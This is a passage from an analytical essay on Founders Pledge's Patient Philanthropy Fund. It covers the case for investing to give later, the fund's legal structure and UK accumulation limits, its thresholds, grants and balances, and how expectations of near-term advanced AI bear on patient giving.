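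Founders Pledge judges that correlations among the three factors don't change its conclusion. This is fairly convincing for investment growth, because an index fund held for ten years can't grow explosively, but less convincing for learning. The largest learning gains produce most of the average gain, and they are also the most likely to attract other funders. If researchers find an opportunity ten times better than anything known today, other donors will hear about it too and may have fully funded it before Mary gives. A commenter on the July post made much the same point, asking why donors should expect both better opportunities later and too little money to fund them.

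### Giving that works like an investment

The comparison so far leaves out investment-like giving. If Mary spends $100,000 persuading someone with similar values to invest $300,000 that they would otherwise never have given, she has tripled the money at once. Invested at 5 per cent a year, her $100,000 would take about 22 years to triple. The $300,000 can also stay invested until better information is available, just as her own money could, so she keeps the full benefit of exogenous learning.

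A gift is investment-like in this sense if its gains go back to the best opportunities available later. Many gifts have effects that grow over time without meeting this condition. A reader of *Investing to Give* argued that the benefits of helping poor people now compound through everything they go on to do. Hoeijmakers replied that the analysis already included most such effects. A family that escapes poverty may do very well for some years, but it will spend part of the gain and the rest will spread through the economy. In his July post, he argued that such gains end up growing no faster than the economy as a whole.

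Building a movement is harder to classify. One commenter worried that people may come to care about the long-term future only through slow contact with others who already do. If so, money couldn't speed this up later, and it might be best to spend a lot on it early. Hoeijmakers agreed in principle but thought it hard to ensure that such growth continued. Trammell has warned that new recruits may spend everything the following year, and that the easiest people to recruit are often those who would have done something similar anyway.

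The essay *Patient vs urgent longtermism has little direct bearing on giving now vs later* questions the comparison itself for longtermist giving, which aims mainly to improve the distant future. The argument for patience is an argument for having more resources later, but giving money away now doesn't always leave a donor's cause with fewer. A grant that trains researchers, for example, may count as an investment for the purposes of this argument. MichaelA leaned towards investing to give but considered this category of grants the main reason he might be wrong.

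In November 2020 a reader asked why, if future insights would be so valuable, donors shouldn't pay to get them sooner and forgo a return of 3 to 5 per cent a year. Hoeijmakers agreed that the case for funding research into which problems matter most was strong, but gave three reasons why investing might still be better. Some insights depend on earlier ones, so reaching them takes time whatever the budget. If one donor doesn't fund the research, someone else might, perhaps with money that would otherwise have gone to something less useful. And a small field can't absorb money quickly, because it takes years to train enough good researchers.

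His point about training would matter more for a donor with $50 million than for Mary, whose $1 million would pay for only a handful of researchers. The point about other funders depends on who they are. A commenter on the July post had described the exercise as working out how much free riding one donor can get away with. Another replied that if everyone else spends too much now and too little later, a donor who invests corrects the balance and harms nobody. That may be true of general spending, but it applies poorly to research, because if every patient donor leaves the research to someone else, the exogenous learning they are all waiting for will arrive late.

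### Keeping the choice open

Investing lets the donor decide later when to give, and this option value counts in its favour. It also gives the donor time to learn about the timing question, which very few people had studied in 2020. Hoeijmakers thought that, unless something extraordinary needed funding immediately, waiting a few years by mistake would do less harm than giving everything away by mistake.

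The "watch then pounce" strategy uses this freedom to wait for an exceptional opportunity. Suppose that each year brings a one in ten chance of an opportunity five times as good as usual. A donor who waits up to ten years for one has a 65 per cent chance of finding it. If they fund an ordinary opportunity when none appears, they do 3.6 times as much good on average as by funding an ordinary one today, before investment returns. A donor who gives on a date fixed in advance does only 1.4 times as much on average. The strategy can therefore work even if opportunities get slightly worse on average. However, the donor must recognise the exceptional opportunity in time, and it must be one that nobody else would have funded anyway.

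Founders Pledge named several developments that could lead a donor to stop waiting. Exogenous learning might slow permanently, as it already had to some extent for work that helps people alive today. Expected investment returns might fall substantially. An extraordinary opportunity might also appear, in which case the donor should spend at least part of the money. The summary sets no numerical threshold for any of these, so the decision depends heavily on the judgement of whoever manages the money.

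The recommendations were more cautious than a reader might expect from a ratio of nine. Founders Pledge called investing to give "a very promising strategy" for individual donors who care about the long term, but said it couldn't confidently claim that investing beat giving today. It advised these donors to at least consider investing to give for part of their philanthropy, with investment-like giving as a possible alternative. It thought members who wanted to help people alive today should consider investing only once a suitable fund existed. It was least confident about investing to help animals, where it expected many investment-like opportunities that might do as well or better. It took the results as a strong argument for setting up a Long-Term Investment Fund.

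All of this advice is for individual donors and becomes less reliable above about $100 million, where diminishing returns apply to the donor's own money as well. Watching and pouncing also has diminishing returns, and Founders Pledge thought a fund of limited size could capture most of the strategy's value.

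## How the report became a fund, and what the fund has done

When Founders Pledge published "Investing to Give", it tentatively expected to open a Long-Term Investment Fund in 2021. *Introducing the Patient Philanthropy Fund* explains that Founders Pledge built the fund because it knew of no existing one to recommend to members who wanted to invest to give. Hoeijmakers (2021) announced the launch on 27 October in *Announcing the Patient Philanthropy Fund*. The fund launched with $1 million from founding donors, including Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and several other technology entrepreneurs. Anyone can contribute, not only members.

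Founders Pledge described the fund as rainy-day savings for humanity. As an example of well-timed philanthropy, it cited the Pugwash Conferences, which contributed to nuclear arms control agreements during the Cold War. The example supports having money ready at a pivotal moment, but it doesn't show that donors need to invest the money for decades first.

### A trust inside a charity

Founders Pledge "incubates" the fund, keeping it inside Founders Pledge Ltd, the UK charity, until it is large enough to stand alone. The fund is a special trust, which is money that a charity holds for one purpose and keeps separate from its general funds. According to Founders Pledge's *Trustees' Report and Consolidated Financial Statements* (2024), the fund has no legal existence of its own. The charity is its sole trustee and has delegated all the management to a committee. Founders Pledge also pays the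 running costs, so each donation is invested in full.

The committee's first members were Trammell, Hoeijmakers, the investor Luke Ding and Max Daniel, who then worked at a foundation for research on global priorities. Eva Vivalt, an economist at the University of Toronto, joined later.

Most of these arrangements address a risk that Founders Pledge had identified in 2020. To guard against value drift, the fund has a legal duty to give its money to charity and a committee chosen for its knowledge of when to give. The January forum post, *Long-term investment fund at Founders Pledge* (2020), had suggested a fixed legal objective to provide "maximum benefit to all sentient beings". This objective would not mention investing, so that later trustees could change the strategy without changing the purpose. The objective on the fund's current page is to safeguard the future of humanity, which is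 narrower and seems to leave out animals except where human survival affects them.

The four original members still sit on the committee, even though Hoeijmakers has left Founders Pledge and Daniel has changed jobs. That is mildly encouraging, but five years is too short to test how well the committee chooses successors. The charity's board, which appointed the committee, changes fairly quickly. Three of its seven trustees at the end of 2024 had joined that year. Existing trustees approve new ones by a two-thirds vote, so trustees who drifted from the original aims could keep choosing people who agreed with them.

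The protection against losing the money is weaker for now, because the fund doesn't yet have the legal separation from Founders Pledge that the report proposed. The trust limits what Founders Pledge may use the money for, but Founders Pledge is still the trustee, and Ding sits on both its board and the committee. At the end of 2024, Founders Pledge had enough unrestricted cash for 19 months of operations. That was above its own minimum of 12 months, but it is a short time compared with the centuries the fund may wait. The fund won't be fully separate until its planned spin-out as an independent charity.

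The fund also makes a grant each year worth less than 1 per cent of its assets. This gives its committee practice in checking a charity, agreeing terms and sending the money, which it might otherwise have to learn in an emergency.

### The 21-year limit on saving income

English law may interfere with the plan much sooner than war or value drift. Under section 14 of the UK Parliament's *Perpetuities and Accumulations Act 2009*, a charitable trust may save up its income for only 21 years from the first day it is allowed to do so. After that, the trustees must spend the income on the trust's purposes. If the period began with the fund's launch, it ends in late 2042.

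The rule applies to income such as dividends, not to rises in share prices. The fund could therefore keep its capital invested after 2042, and the Act sets no date by which a charity must close. But the rule could greatly slow the fund's growth. Suppose that shares return 5 per cent a year after inflation, and dividends account for 2 of those points. Once the trustees have to spend the dividends, the fund grows at 3 per cent. Over 200 years, a dollar would become about $550 instead of about $17,000. With the 3 per cent a year of loss and drift used earlier, the fund's expected value would stop growing in 2042. Spending the dividends would still do good, but the trustees would be giving away about 2 per cent of the fund every year, at least twice as much as the current policy allows.

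The fund might avoid this limit in several ways. The limit doesn't apply where a court or the Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, has provided for the income to be saved. Founders Pledge mentions no such exemption in its accounts' description of the fund. The section also covers only property held on trust, so a charitable company that owned its investments outright might fall outside it. The legal form of the spin-out therefore matters. Managers could also choose companies that pay small dividends, though the fund would then hold less than the whole market. The spin-out looks easier, because the Act exempts transfers from one charity to another from its 125-year limit on future interests in property.

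Non-charitable trusts have more freedom to save their income. According to HMRC's *Trusts, Settlements and Estates Manual*, those created since April 2010 can do so for as long as they last. Restrictions on saving income go back to a rich man's will in the 1790s, which shut out all his living descendants while his estate grew. Critics feared that such fortunes could eventually threaten the power of the Crown.

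Bouchard makes a modern version of this argument. He repeats the philosopher David Thorstad's claim that patient philanthropy is illegal in most Western democracies. He also puts the chance that countries like England would ban it at about 100 per cent if foundations grew as large as simple extrapolation implies. England hasn't banned it, but the law is already less favourable to the fund than is assumed in projections of several centuries of compound growth.

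### The three thresholds

Founders Pledge set three sizes at which the fund would change. Hoeijmakers told a reader on the launch post that such targets are always somewhat arbitrary, but gave reasons for each.

| Size | What changes | Hoeijmakers's reasons |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | The fund opens | Early conversations suggested it was achievable, and it was enough to make people comfortable giving $100,000 or more |
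| $10 million | The fund can add actively managed and mission-aligned investments, and more research partners | Private equity becomes practical at roughly this size, given its costs, risks and barriers to entry |
| $100 million | The fund becomes independent | It could pay its own costs, use any type of investment, and would be too great a responsibility for Founders Pledge's board |

The fund can also become independent after ten years, in October 2031. Hoeijmakers said that Founders Pledge wanted to commit clearly to letting the fund go at some point. But the launch announcement requires at least $10 million for the fund to become independent on that date, and Founders Pledge repeated this condition in November 2024. The fund's current page, Founders Pledge's *Patient Philanthropy Fund*, omits the condition and says the fund will become independent after ten years or at $100 million.

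Whether the minimum still applies could matter as soon as 2031. If it does and the fund is too small that year, the fund stays inside Founders Pledge with no further deadline. Without a minimum, the fund could become independent with only a few million dollars and would have to cover its own running costs. For a charity with $4 million, even $100,000 a year for staff, accounts and legal advice would take 2.5 per cent of its assets, half of a 5 per cent return.

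### The money so far

In February 2022, Founders Pledge began putting the donations into a Vanguard fund that tracks global shares. By November 2024, donors had contributed £1.52 million, and the investments were worth £1.99 million ($2.58 million). The gain of about 30 per cent isn't a three-year return, because some donations arrived partway through this period. In November 2026, the fund's page showed $3.25 million (£2.41 million).

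In sterling, the fund grew by about 10 per cent a year between the two dates, including any new donations. It would have to grow by about 25 per cent a year to reach $10 million by late 2031. If the shares return 7 per cent a year before inflation, donors would have to add nearly $1 million every year to meet that target. They gave the equivalent of about $2 million in the first three years, and probably half of that was the launch money.

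Recent giving seems to have been much slower. Founders Pledge reported that the UK charity held £2.06 million of listed investments at the end of 2024. The fund is close to that size, so it probably makes up nearly all of those investments. Rising prices added about £292,000 to them during the year, while new purchases added only about £30,000. In November 2024, Founders Pledge still hoped to reach $10 million "within the next couple of years", but two years later the fund had about a third of that.

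The four grants listed so far add up to just under $12,000:

- **2022, $2,000.** The Peace and Security Funders Group used it for an analysis by its director, Alex Toma, of nuclear security funding after the MacArthur Foundation left the field.
- **2023, $2,000.** This went to the Emerging Challenges Fund at Longview Philanthropy, which supports work on catastrophic risks.
- **2024, $2,600.** The Centre for Long-Term Resilience received it for advice to the British government on extreme risks from AI and biotechnology.
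- **2025, $5,393.** This went to METR, which measures what AI systems can do without human help, including how long a task they can complete.

The fund has made no large grant. Founders Pledge introduces its impact report for 2025 by saying that a quiet year is "exactly what safeguarding the long-term future looks like". That fairly describes a fund meant to wait, but a fund whose managers had missed the right time to spend would have equally quiet years. The small grants only slightly help distinguish the two. They give the committee practice with the procedure, but deciding where to send $2,000 is very different from deciding whether to spend $3 million this year.

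Some critics doubted from the start that the world needed another pot of savings. Rojc (2021), in *A New Fund Wants to Embrace "Patient Philanthropy"*, pointed to the trillions already in foundation endowments, donor-advised funds and rich people's investments. He argued that the will to spend this money is missing when disaster strikes, and that even $100 million left to grow for decades would come to no more than today's richest people can already give on a whim. He suggested that the fund choose one threat and use its small grants to build expertise in it.

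Rojc is right that $3 million can't serve as an emergency fund for humanity. But a dollar in the fund could still do more good than a dollar given now, because a small gift can matter a lot if it reaches something that larger donors have missed. The existing wealth may also not stay available for these causes. The founders of Good Ventures, the main funder of Open Philanthropy, aim to spend their fortune within their lifetimes, according to Open Philanthropy's *Our progress in 2024 and plans for 2025*. Trammell told a reporter at the launch that the fund would do most good after a sharp rise in need or a fall in funding. Such a fall might come if large donors have spent their money by the middle of the century.

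### If the decisive years are near

Progress in AI is now the most serious challenge to the fund. If people will soon make the decisions that determine how advanced AI turns out, money that arrives afterwards may do little to safeguard the future. Founders Pledge acknowledged in 2024 that experts had come to expect advanced AI sooner and that some donors were reconsidering patient philanthropy as a result. Its *Global Catastrophic Risks Program*, which describes its work in 2026, says that advanced AI systems are "arriving sooner than expected".

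The effect on the earlier estimate can be large. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance each year that donations stop being able to influence the outcome. The chance that they still can after ten years is about 35 per cent. A dollar that would otherwise have been worth $1.20 of giving is then worth about $0.42 on average. For waiting to break even, a later dollar would have to do about 2.4 times as much good as one given today, in the cases where donations can still influence the outcome.

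This applies to Mary's fixed ten years, whereas the fund can spend at any time. If the committee sees the end coming, it can give everything away first, but it would still have to find people who could use the money in time. Hoeijmakers had argued against hurrying because researchers take years to train. If time is short, the same delay is a reason to start early, since a large grant in the last year would come too late to fund five years of training.

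AI could also make the fund richer. A global index fund owns shares in the large listed AI companies, and if AI speeds up economic growth, returns may rise well above 5 per cent. At 15 per cent a year, money doubles in about five years instead of 14. The fund would then be larger in the scenario that worries its donors. But other holders of AI shares would also have more to give, so each extra dollar might achieve less, and the higher returns would be useful only if there were still time to spend them.

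Trammell still accepts the case for patience. When Bouchard asked what a patient donor must assume about advanced AI, Trammell replied that he had considered many such speculative questions at length. He thought they probably didn't outweigh his central argument about people's impatience, but granted that they might.

Founders Pledge itself favours splitting donations between the Patient Philanthropy Fund and its Global Catastrophic Risks Fund, which it opened in 2022 to make grants now against similar dangers. Founders Pledge's *How the Patient Philanthropy and Global Catastrophic Risks Funds work together*, written soon afterwards, illustrates this with invented donors. Alex expects powerful AI fairly soon, built much like existing systems, and thinks current safety research is promising, so Alex gives 80 per cent to the Global Catastrophic Risks Fund and 20 per cent to the patient one.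 Bo gives 20 per cent and 80 per cent instead, because Bo expects future AI to work so differently that today's safety research may be of little use, and thinks a sudden breakthrough could create an urgent need for enormous sums.

Founders Pledge's more recent view of AI is closer to Alex's, which suggests giving most of the money now. Bo's worry about a sudden need for money is still partly valid, but only a much larger fund could meet that need.

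Splitting also does not fit well with the reasoning in the report. Mary wants the highest expected impact, and her gift is too small to change the value of the next dollar much in either fund, so she should put all of it wherever she expects it to do more good. Founders Pledge concedes that this follows even if one fund looks only 2 per cent better, but replies that such estimates are too uncertain to rely on and that a donor who finds two worldviews plausible may sensibly support both. That is a reasonable way to give, but the same uncertainty applies to the ninefold average that made investing look so good in 2020.

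Donors have mostly chosen to spend now. The Global Catastrophic Risks Fund received $8.25 million in 2025, according to Founders Pledge's *GCR Fund Impact Report* (2025). The Patient Philanthropy Fund's balance rose by about $670,000 in the two years to November 2026, including investment gains. The entrepreneur Jean-Baptiste Rudelle says in Founders Pledge's *Reducing global catastrophic risks* that he chose the Global Catastrophic Risks Fund because AI and geopolitical tension make this decade "uniquely decisive".

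The faster fund granted only $1.68 million in 2025 and had $7.46 million available that December, more than twice what the patient fund holds now. Much of the money had arrived late in the year, and Founders Pledge planned to spend the vast majority of it in the following quarters. Even so, the unspent balance somewhat supports Bouchard's argument that a foundation doing active work can redirect its money in an emergency without needing a separate patient fund.

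### What would make the fund spend

Whether the fund can respond to AI in time depends on what its committee would count as a reason to spend. In *Long-term investment fund at Founders Pledge*, Founders Pledge had named a much higher risk of expropriation and legal changes that make investing much less attractive, in addition to the conditions in the report. It had also said that an extraordinary opportunity should be one that nobody else seemed likely to fund. On its current page, Founders Pledge says only that the fund will step in at an extraordinary time, need or opportunity. Elsewhere it has given the example of a pandemic that threatens humanity's survival, in which the managers of the Global Catastrophic Risks Fund would help the patient fund decide whom to support.

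None of these descriptions includes a probability, a sum of money or a date by which the committee must review its position. Without a published test, it is hard for donors to judge the committee's decisions. Founders Pledge wrote in November 2024 that no outsized need or opportunity had yet demanded a large grant, but it did not explain how close AI had come to doing so. There are good reasons to avoid a rigid rule, since nobody in 2021 could have listed every danger that might appear over several centuries, and a rule written for pandemics might fit AI badly. A short yearly statement of what the committee had considered funding, and why it had decided to wait, would let donors check its judgement without binding it to such a rule.
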